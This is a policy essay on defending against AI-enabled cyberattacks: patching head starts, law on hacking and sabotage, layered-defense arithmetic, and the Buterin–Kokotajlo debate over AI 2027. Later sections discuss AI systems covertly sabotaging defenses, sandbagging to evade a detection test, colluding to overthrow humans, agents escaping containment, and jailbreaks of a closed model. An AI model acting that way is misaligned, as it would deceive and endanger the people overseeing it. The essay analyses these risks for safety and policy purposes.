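| 6 months | 51% | 31% | 14% |
| 12 months | 72% | 56% | 37% |
| 24 months | 85% | 75% | 61% |

A four-month head start is nearly enough for operators who take a month on average to install fixes. Operators who take a year on average would still have 72 percent of their machines exposed after four months, and would need a head start of about 28 months to reduce that to 10 percent. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, but 61 percent of the slower operators' machines would still lack the fix by then.

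The share of machines protected depends only on the ratio of the head start, *h*, to the installation time, *τ*, so halving the installation time protects as many machines as doubling the head start. For an operator that takes a year to install defenses, extending the head start from four months to seven would protect 16 more machines in every 100. Halving the installation time would protect 20 more, without restricting anyone's access to AI. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, though patching twice as fast may be very expensive for a plant that can't pause operations.

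The calculation optimistically assumes that the fix exists at the start. If writing it takes two months, only two of the four months remain to install it. The unpatched share then rises from 2 to 14 percent for the fast operators and from 72 to 85 percent for the slow ones. If the fix takes more than four months, as it did for most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by May, every machine is still exposed when the attackers catch up. A company that needs the model to check its own code also loses the time it spends waiting for approval.

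Machines don't all have the same chance of getting a fix, either. Suppose 80 percent of them wait a month on average and the other 20 percent wait two years. The overall average is 5.6 months, for which the formula gives 49 percent unpatched after four months. The real figure would be only 18 percent, because most machines update quickly. But after two years 7 percent would still be unpatched, compared with the formula's 1 percent. Extending the head start from four months to seven would reduce the unpatched share only from 18 to 15 percent, because nearly all the machines left would be slow ones. An average can hide these slow machines, so a government should ask how long the slowest operators take, especially if they include power and water companies.

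Defenders can't assume the head start will be free of attacks, because some attackers won't wait for an open-weight model. They may work out the flaw from the published fix or persuade the closed model to help them. In OpenAI's own tests of the second method, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance should be lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further filters and can close accounts.

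Attackers won't reach every unpatched machine, but a criminal gang may need only one. Even if just 2% of a million machines are unpatched, 20,000 are exposed.

New models also keep revealing new flaws. Suppose a new batch of flaws appears every four months and attackers are always four months behind. Each time attackers caught up, a machine that takes a year on average to install fixes would be exposed to about two and a half batches, including older ones it still hadn't fixed. A machine that takes a month on average would almost always be exposed to none.

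The early forecast is the most useful part of Toner's idea for slow operators. A water company can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but if it learns a year in advance that AI will soon be able to attack its controllers, it can take them off the internet, hire a technician and practice running the plant by hand.

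## What the law lets defenders do

Most of the law on computer defense depends on who owns the machine and whether the owner has agreed. A water company can disconnect its own controllers from the internet without asking anyone, but it can't lawfully log in to a stranger's infected router and repair it without the owner's permission, even if the router is attacking its plant.

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it commits a crime, according to the copy of the US Code that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 11 November 2026. The Act also punishes people who damage computers, and it makes no general exception for good motives. According to an older manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section, the Act exempts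 police and intelligence agencies when their activity is lawfully authorized, so an agency still needs a warrant or some other source of authority.

| Act, from least to most intrusive | Who may do it in the United States now | Plans that need more |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own systems | Any owner | None |
| Testing other people's systems | Anyone with the owner's permission | Normal-technology view, deterrence |
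| Sharing threat data | Any company, with legal protection that keeps expiring | Normal-technology view, deterrence |
| Cleaning machines that other people own | The FBI, with a warrant | Any plan that expects to stop an escaped agent |
| Striking back at an attacker | Military and intelligence agencies | None asks for a private right to do it |
| Sabotaging a foreign datacenter | The same agencies, on the president's orders | Deterrence |

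### Testing for weaknesses

A network's owner may let AI agents attack it, subject mainly to the owner's contracts with cloud and software suppliers. Outsiders need the owner's permission, usually in a document that lists the machines, dates and methods. A bug bounty gives the same permission to the public. An AI tester can easily exceed its permission, for example by following a connection from a hospital's server to a supplier's server, which the hospital can't authorize it to test.

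In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helps, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits. A safe harbor in law would give researchers who follow set rules firmer protection. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list safe harbors for AI safety research among the measures that both sides of the debate support. They add that Congress and federal agencies have yet to take concrete action, but don't say what rules a safe harbor should set.

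A stranger's AI agent could crash a hospital's old medical device just by scanning it, so a sensible safe harbor would give research on AI models broader protection than research on equipment in use. Owners of that equipment could publish standing permission to test it. A 2020 directive told federal civilian agencies to do this, and extending the practice to publicly funded hospitals would provide much of the friendly testing that Kapoor and Narayanan want.

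Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to require tests of how well AI companies guard their model weights, and to check whether the safeguards on AI models stop people from getting help with weapons. They argue that government has to be involved because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They don't want governments to license AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its AI to cause serious harm.

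### Sharing threat data

A company that discovers a new attack method could warn its competitors, but its lawyers may worry about privacy claims, antitrust law and lawsuits over what the warning reveals. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those risks. It offers privacy and liability protections to companies that share data on threats and vulnerabilities with government and each other, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

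Congress gave the Act a ten-year term. It lapsed during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again early in 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the Act's current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share warnings in real time.

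A long renewal of the Act is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He should lose the chair in January, since Democrats won both houses in November, but a single senator can still slow a bill. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding law of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It would save the Act only if it included an extension, as the last one did.

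A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but cautious lawyers would have more reason to object to it. Industry groups told House leaders that the Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, depends on the Act's protections. Gold Eagle brings companies and agencies together to find and patch flaws quickly, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan ask of government. Their plan would suffer if Congress let the Act lapse again, though they don't discuss that risk.

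Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell connected products or software in the EU to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited, such as most of the thousands that Glasswing has found.

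The EU law also applies poorly to AI agents. It defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and it is unclear whether an agent that escapes from a test counts as a malicious actor. Even if it does, the law requires the maker of the flawed product to report the exploitation, but may not require the company running the agent to tell anyone.

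Hendrycks and colleagues want intelligence agencies to tell AI companies more about how foreign spies operate. They would also loosen the legal limits on background checks and share information about employees whom AI companies had fired as serious security risks. Sharing this information could expose a spy who moves between companies, but a mistake in it could end an innocent person's career, and their proposal includes no way to contest one. Buterin prefers data that everyone can see and doesn't address the legal risks of publishing it.

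### Cleaning machines that belong to other people

Criminals and spies often attack through computers whose owners have no idea that anything is wrong. American police can clean such machines remotely if a judge approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains that investigators used to have trouble working out which court to ask when they didn't know where a computer was. A change to the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* that took effect in December 2016 lets one magistrate judge authorize remote searches beyond the court's own district in two cases:

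- someone has used technology to hide the computer's location;
- investigators are looking into unauthorized damage to computers in five or more districts.

The draft in the committee papers from U.S. Courts (2015) adds that officers must make reasonable efforts to give notice of the search.

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, a clean-up of hacked routers. Russian military intelligence had taken over home and office routers in more than 23 states and used them to steal passwords. With a court's approval, the FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored legitimate settings and blocked the route the Russians had used to get in. The FBI had tested the commands extensively on the affected router models, and owners could undo the changes with a factory reset. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports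 that the FBI changed thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge, although MeriTalk reports that officials didn't say how many they had targeted.

In November, investigators cleaned more than 100 infected servers that were spreading a program called Gootloader. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) says the program had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Criminals had used it in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million in total. Internet providers and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation helped warn the owners of infected systems.

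These operations show that a court can approve changes to many private machines at once, but they usually come late and leave owners with work to do. After Masquerade, owners still had to update their routers' software or replace those that no longer received updates. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not repairs. A judge who reads it narrowly might refuse a more ambitious clean-up, such as installing new software on thousands of machines.

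An escaped AI agent could also fall outside the rule's second case. Investigators could probably use that case if the agent spread by breaking into computers across the country, but not if it rented servers with stolen money, because it would not have damaged the machines it ran on. They would then have to show that someone had hidden the agent's location, or ask the cloud company to shut down the account. None of the four plans proposes changing this rule, though all of them would need some way to remove an agent from machines its developer doesn't own.

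### Making someone pay

Buterin proposes liability rules that would give owners a reason to protect their machines before the FBI has to. He would start with liability for the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. He thinks making them pay for harm would favor tools that respond closely to people over agents that act on their own for long periods. He answers the usual objection, that a user may be anonymous or have no money, by arguing that the average customer of an AI company can pay and that such customers will demand products that don't expose them to lawsuits.

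He accepts that this isn't enough, so he would also consider holding developers and AI service providers liable, since both have money and influence over a model's safety. This would be less effective for open-weight models, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

His proposal to make owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks is less familiar, because the owner is also a victim. Current American law mostly holds the intruder responsible. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, victims can sue the person who broke in, but they can't sue under the Act over negligently designed hardware or software.

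The right penalty would be hard to set. If a court had divided Gootloader's known American losses equally among 25,000 infected computers, each owner would have owed $1,152, which might persuade a household to update its computer. Divided the same way, a $10 billion catastrophe would cost each owner $400,000, which many couldn't pay. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer could charge careless owners more before anything went wrong. Buterin doesn't say how a court should divide the losses, or whether an owner who had installed every available patch would still have to pay.

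Liability also doesn't apply to militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. He expects any safety law to exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it.

### Striking back

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* says the provisions that ban hacking also appear to ban victims from breaking into an attacker's computer to stop an attack. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have let some victims who first notified the FBI go outside their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker, but Congress never passed it.

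The present ban on striking back is sensible because attackers work through other people's machines. A company that retaliated against a Masquerade router would have hit a family or a small business, and an AI acting in seconds would have had even less time to find that out. None of the plans proposes a private right to strike back. Buterin supports decentralized defense, but he wants tools that work better for protecting than for destroying, which rules out a program that disables strangers' computers.

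The US government has wider powers. In 2018 Congress authorized the president and the defense secretary to direct Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to disrupt an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The response must be proportional. The military must notify Congress about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Intelligence agencies can act covertly if the president signs a written finding that the action supports a foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The president must normally report the action to Congress's intelligence committees.

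### Sabotaging a foreign datacenter

The 2018 authorization doesn't clearly cover the sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence plan, because training a powerful AI isn't a cyberattack on the United States. A president could try to rely instead on a covert-action finding or on constitutional powers as commander in chief. The covert-action law forbids actions that would violate the Constitution or a US statute but doesn't mention international law, so secret sabotage is easier to justify under US law than under international law.

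Under the UN Charter, states may not use force against one another except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A missile strike on a datacenter is plainly a use of force. China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither could get approval to strike the other. Some governments accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is far from being one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming self-defense, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

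The law is less clear about quietly spoiling a training run. Most lawyers would probably not call it force if it caused no physical damage, but it could still violate the other country's sovereignty. France says a cyber operation can break a separate rule protecting sovereignty, while Britain says no such rule exists.

A state may sometimes answer another state's illegal act with a countermeasure, a measure that would otherwise be illegal. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. The injured state should normally first demand that the other state stop. Covert sabotage fits this last condition poorly, although some governments say they can skip the warning in urgent cases.

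A countermeasure is legal only in response to an earlier illegal act, and no treaty forbids a country from building superintelligence, so a countermeasure against one that does would be hard to justify. A state could instead plead necessity, arguing that breaking a rule was the only way to avoid a grave and imminent danger. But a state that helped create the danger can't use this defense, so a government racing to build the same technology would have trouble invoking it.

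Hendrycks and Khoja, who see sabotage as proportionate self-defense, argue that a bid for total power can count as an act of war. They cite no law for this, but expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes. That could happen, since states change international law by acting differently and accepting new justifications. But a rule that let each great power decide when a rival's research had become an attack would be very easy to abuse, and weaker countries would have good reason to reject it.

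The plan also relies on advance threats, and the UN Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal, though it declined to rule on nuclear deterrence. Publicly announcing what would trigger a strike may therefore make deterrence clearer but harder to justify legally.

A treaty would help with much of this. If the United States and China agreed not to start fully autonomous AI research, a violation would be illegal and could justify countermeasures short of force. The "joint off-switch" that Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest would be better still, because a state can lawfully consent in advance to having its own project stopped.

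### Ordinary laws and emergency powers

A government can also control AI at home through its powers over companies. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of their three marks such an intervention has, the stronger the reasons for it must be. Applying the marks to the other plans' proposals gives mixed results.

| Measure | Acts before anyone demonstrates harm | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
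|---|---|---|---|
| Court-approved clean-up of routers | No | Slightly | No |
| Liability for owners of hijacked equipment | No | Yes | No |
| Mandatory safeguard testing | Often | Yes | Not if Congress requires it |
| Licensing of advanced chips | Often | Yes | Partly, if officials stretch existing export law |
| Emergency order restricting AI models | Often | Yes | Yes |

The test is useful for comparing measures but doesn't settle whether one is worthwhile. The lack of demonstrated harm is a stronger objection to restricting a chatbot than to restricting a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this when they say that strong enough reasons can justify precaution.

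Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency powers will grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that investigators should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, for example whether officials should approve every model release or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

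Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers apply for a license that identifies each advanced chip, its buyer and any planned transfer. Sellers with good records could earn an exemption if they reported every time a chip was resold or moved. The Commerce Department already licenses many exports of these chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter export controls to the year-end defense bill. Tracking resales within the United States would probably require a new law.

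The national-lead texts give little detail about the legal basis for such large plans. Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to join a government project more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts, and thinks Congress would have to be involved because of the cost and the need for checks and balances. Amodei mostly asks for ordinary legislation. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in its 2024 proposal for a superintelligence project. It wanted AI supplies to have the highest priority rating under the system that implements the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same Act as an example of a shortcut that tempts governments because it needs no vote in Congress.

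### Acting at machine speed

An AI that defends its owner's network can already block a connection, cancel a password or isolate a machine within seconds. It doesn't need a warrant, because the owner has agreed. The Information Sharing Act also lets a security company take defensive measures on a customer's systems with written consent, although it doesn't protect measures that harm or break into other people's machines. A small water utility could therefore sign a contract in advance that lets an outside company's AI disconnect its pumps from the internet at any hour. This needs no new law, but none of the plans gives this option much attention.

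Judges can approve warrants by telephone or electronically, so getting one can be quick. The agents in July took just under 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's systems, which would probably have been enough time for an investigator with good evidence to reach a judge. Nobody had that evidence in time, so better detection would have helped more than a power to act without a warrant.

A judge could also approve an automated response before anyone knows which machines it will apply to. The warrant might describe a particular infection, list the exact commands, and let an AI send them to any matching computer for a limited period. The Masquerade commands would have suited this method because the FBI had written and tested them beforehand. The method wouldn't work if the AI had to invent a new way into each machine, because the Constitution requires a warrant to specify what officers may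 search and seize.

Limits on speed would be useful too. Suppose a clean-up command disables one machine in 200. If an AI sent it to 25,000 machines at once, it would disable about 125 of them, perhaps including some in hospitals. If the warrant required a pause after the first 500, the AI would disable two or three on average before the pause. There would be a 92 percent chance of disabling at least one, so the people in charge would probably have some warning before the command went to the remaining machines.

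The law is less clear about who would be guilty if a defensive AI broke into a stranger's computer on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and the company using the AI might truthfully say that nobody intended it. OpenAI could say the same about what happened in July. Prosecutors could answer that a company shows enough intent when it tells an agent to pursue intruders, knowing that the agent may leave the network. Courts haven't settled the question. Civil liability of the kind Buterin proposes would be easier to apply, because the victim wouldn't have to prove a crime.

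Military rules are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it did not cover cyber capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list meaningful human control of AI-assisted military command among the problems that technology alone can't solve. Automating the steps they describe from covert sabotage to open attack would be especially dangerous, because each step is supposed to give a government time to back down.

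Working across national borders would delay defenders more than getting court approval would. Masquerade covered only the American part of the Russian network, and the Gootloader operation needed police in several countries. An agent that copied itself to servers in ten countries could move between them in minutes, while investigators would have to ask ten governments for help. Defenders would save more of that time by making agreements beforehand, with officials on call in each country and a short list of permitted actions, than by using a faster AI.

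## How each plan argues that its defense is enough

Defenders with good tools, a head start and a judge's permission may still let too much harm through. A sufficiency argument is a plan's stated reason for thinking its defenses will keep harm tolerable. A complete one would cover which harm counts as failure, which attacker the defense has to stop, how it stops them, what evidence supports this, what conditions it depends on, and what people should do if it fails. None of the four families of plans has a complete argument, and two don't claim that defense alone is enough.

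| Plan | What would count as failure | Do its supporters claim that defense is enough? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-technology view | No stated level of harm | They say defenders often gain, if society invests | Change course if AI develops differently |
| d/acc | Catastrophe, or permanent rule by one person, state or AI | Not if superintelligence is only a few years away | Liability, then a hardware pause |
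| Deterrence | A rival's dominance, a catastrophic terrorist attack, or an AI that nobody controls | No | Stronger sabotage, and hardened infrastructure |
| National lead | An authoritarian state leading in AI | They say a lead helps, without showing how large a lead is enough | Slower development, in Amodei's latest essays |

### What layers of defense can achieve

Only the deterrence plan includes a number for tolerable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues take it from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three chances in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near this figure, but they expect a race to push officials toward accepting 10 percent or more.

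Defenders usually try to keep risk low by adding layers, so that an attack must get past all of them. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. Over 1,000 attempts, attackers succeed once on average and have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000).

Layers may also share a fault, for example because they all run on the same AI model. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shared fault that lets every attack through, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to about 51 (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1), but the chance of at least one success rises only from 63 to 65 percent. Shared faults therefore matter a great deal to a bank concerned with its total losses. They matter much less against a pathogen that needs to escape only once, because the three layers would probably fail even without a shared fault.

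Two more independent layers would cut the 63 percent chance to 1 percent if there were no shared fault, but the shared fault would keep it at 5 percent or higher however many layers the defenders added.

Cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 percent to about 10 percent, as a fourth layer would. Nonproliferation and resilience can substitute for each other to this extent, so the choice between them depends on which is cheaper and lasts longer. These figures are probably optimistic, because real attackers learn from failure and look for the weakest target.

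### How often is "often"?

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that giving defenders powerful AI "often" shifts the balance in their favor. They name no level of harm that would prove them wrong, because they think nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe. They say there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no exact model to calculate from, as there is for poker. So they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong.

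That is a sensible way to choose policies under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the policies are enough, because a policy can be worth having in every possible future and still be far too weak in one of them.

*AI as Normal Technology* includes a fallback in case its view of AI is wrong, which is to separate its resilience policies into two groups. Most of them, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, should help however AI develops. Others, including open model releases and spreading regulation among many agencies, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing this second group cautiously and being ready to change course. It suggests watching how fast people adopt new AI applications, but it doesn't say how fast would be too fast. Changing course also couldn't undo an open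 model release, because nobody can recall weights that are already public.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. One is that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, without alignment, which means getting the AI itself to act as its developers intend. Another is that policymakers can give "speculative" risks a lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Astronomers had years to keep measuring, but people might not find out whether an AI risk is real until the disaster happens.

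The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* challenges Narayanan and Kapoor on biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. They answer this kind of criticism by saying that defenses against existing bioterrorism also work against AI-assisted attacks. That is true of each attempt, but if AI made attempts ten times as common, the same defenses would let ten times as many through.

### Thompson's objection

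In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the normal-technology essay one of the wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI, then asks what happens if it's wrong. He describes an alternative in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, giving the first country to achieve this a lasting advantage in world power.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out a critic's objection to their views on safety. The critic argues that every general-purpose technology brings dangers that earlier ones don't prepare people for. AI seems worse than most because its dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers knowing. He concludes that the government may have to stop companies from selling some products.

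Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders don't have to foresee a danger to prepare for it. The first computer worms, which spread by themselves from machine to machine, were unprecedented and did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded with better browsers, operating systems and patching, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the move to powerful AI won't be smooth by default and that limiting access might help for a while. But they argue that a country that relied mainly on limits would be unprepared for attackers if a breakthrough made training cheap.

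They also warn that early restrictions tend to reach too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. They acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted new government powers, as when terrorism with dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance.

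Their reply makes a stronger case that restriction has downsides than that resilience would be enough. People could learn from the first computer worms because the damage was recoverable, and a pandemic might not give them that chance. Thompson's point also counts against some resilience measures more than others. A list of dangerous DNA sequences helps only against the sequences it includes, while backups, clean air and trained staff also help against attacks that nobody predicted.

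### What more investment does

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a more general reason to expect defenders to gain eventually. They argue that when both sides put more resources into a conflict, in some cases the extra resources help attackers at first and defenders later. When armies are small, for example, an invader can find gaps in the border, but those gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover all of it.

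They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have tools that find any given flaw with probability *p*. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that they found and the defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find | Left for attackers if defenders fix half of what they find |
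|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The middle column supports Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, although the defenders' position worsens before it improves. In the last column, vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed, so attackers gain from every improvement in the shared tools and the balance never shifts toward defenders. Mozilla belongs in the middle column, while most open-source projects and water companies are closer to the last one.

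### The hardware pause

Buterin doesn't claim that d/acc's defenses would be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. In that case, he would try liability first. If he became convinced that a stronger measure was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. The cut would come when a nearly superintelligent AI showed signs of doing things that risked catastrophe. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

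The simplest version requires owners to register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is. He prefers building the switch into industrial chips, which would need weekly approval to keep running. Laptops and phones would be exempt. He thinks governments would find it harder to exempt an army from this than from a legal order to switch machines off. He argues that merely having the switch would do developers little harm, and that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win or lose a fast fight against a runaway AI.

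The pause is well suited to an emergency, but somebody has to install the switch long before one. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the switch from today, chips with the switch would provide half of the total after one year and three quarters after two. Their share would reach 90 percent only after about three years and four months, and 99 percent after more than six and a half years. The critics who persuaded Buterin to add the pause expected human-level AI in about three years.

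A pause would also switch off most Defender AI, since the strongest models run on industrial chips. Defenders would have to work with ordinary tools and models small enough to run on a laptop. The pause might still be worthwhile, because installing patches and air filters depends more on people and money than on AI.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In the darker of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence and wrongly believes the system is safe. An AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and covers prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, which go unnoticed until it triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the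 few survivors.

Vitalik Buterin replied that July. He expects superhuman AI to take longer than the story does, but he accepts its timing for the sake of argument and disputes its ending. In the story, the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin considers what would happen if both sides had advanced AI. He argues that if the strongest AI can build factories across whole landscapes by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

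In biology, he counts on rapid sequencing to expose a silent attack early. He admits that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks the defense doesn't have to win cleanly, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would hesitate to launch an attack that was likely to partly fail. This argument is weaker if the AI expects people to shut it down, since it would then have less to lose and might attack anyway.

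In cybersecurity, he expects attackers to do well only while they alone have a superintelligent tool for finding flaws. Once developers have one too, they can run it on every program before release. Some flaws would remain where it is hard to define what a program should do, or where security hardly matters, but he thinks neither is true of the systems that keep people alive. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. He supports his forecast with a survey by an AI research tool that shows flaws per thousand lines of code falling, which is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion.

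To defend people against superhuman persuasion, he would give each of them an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal only to them. This AI could help even if it were slightly weaker than the persuader. His early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumors. Since some people probably won't have such an AI in time, he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

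In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answers the criticism passage by passage on LessWrong. He agrees that real events would probably be messier than the story, that longer timelines would leave more room for defense, and that it is risky to assume that building a single dominant AI is the only way forward. He would like countries to regulate advanced AI together. He disagrees mainly about who would build the defenses.

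In Kokotajlo's story, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people couldn't trust their personal AI assistants. The leading companies have absorbed their competitors or driven them out of business. The only organizations able to make Buterin's protective devices are run by the AI planning the attack, which would sabotage the devices. Kokotajlo also fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

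He also thinks Buterin sets the bar for defense too low. France might protect its people from disease and its power grid from hackers, and still lose a war against huge numbers of robots built in the United States and China.

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski doubts that more competition would help much, because even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. This is the same problem as the shared fault in the layered-defense example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead.

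Tom Davidson is more optimistic. He argues that an attacker would also need years to roll out physical infrastructure, so defenders six months behind might still be in time. He also proposes a test for sabotage. Employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

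Kokotajlo replies that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious, but too few to act. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks the test could have a substantial effect if the whole company took part, and Kokotajlo agrees. So the test is worth running, but it works best at a company that already distrusts its AI.

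Finnveden and Davidson also argue about whether several disloyal AIs would unite. Finnveden thinks the AIs might cooperate to overthrow people and divide the spoils. Davidson suggests that one could betray the others to humans for a reward, and that laws and courts would make the humans' promise easier to believe. Finnveden thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough, even if a large offer would save them. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, says people couldn't check whether a superintelligence was keeping its side of the bargain.

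This dispute depends more on whether a trustworthy AI will exist near the frontier and outside the leader's control than on filters and software. Buterin more or less says this when he writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. For now, the world looks more like the one Buterin assumes. There are several leading developers, and open-weight models are about four months behind them. But that gap would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

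Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, showing who builds the defenses and when. The request is fair because Buterin describes a well-defended world but says little about how people would reach it before the attack.

### Whether good AI can protect against bad AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that trustworthy AI might not be enough. He expects that someone will eventually build a dangerous system, through carelessness or by mistake. Destroying something is often easier than protecting it. The owners of a well-behaved AI also want it to obey the law, respect other people's property and wait for their approval, all limits that an out-of-control AI ignores.

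The law strengthens Byrnes's argument, because a defender needs a warrant or the owner's consent to clean a stranger's server, while a rogue agent can just break in. The argument is weaker for defenses that people put in place beforehand. An air filter doesn't need permission to work during an attack, and neither does software without flaws. This is a good reason to prefer what Buterin calls armoring the sheep to hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo replies that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

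Buterin also argues that strong defenses in some domains can make up for weak ones elsewhere. Whether they do depends on the attack. If defenses in one domain stop 99 percent of attacks and defenses in another stop 50 percent, an attacker who has to get through both succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, but an attacker who can choose either will pick the weaker one and succeed half the time.

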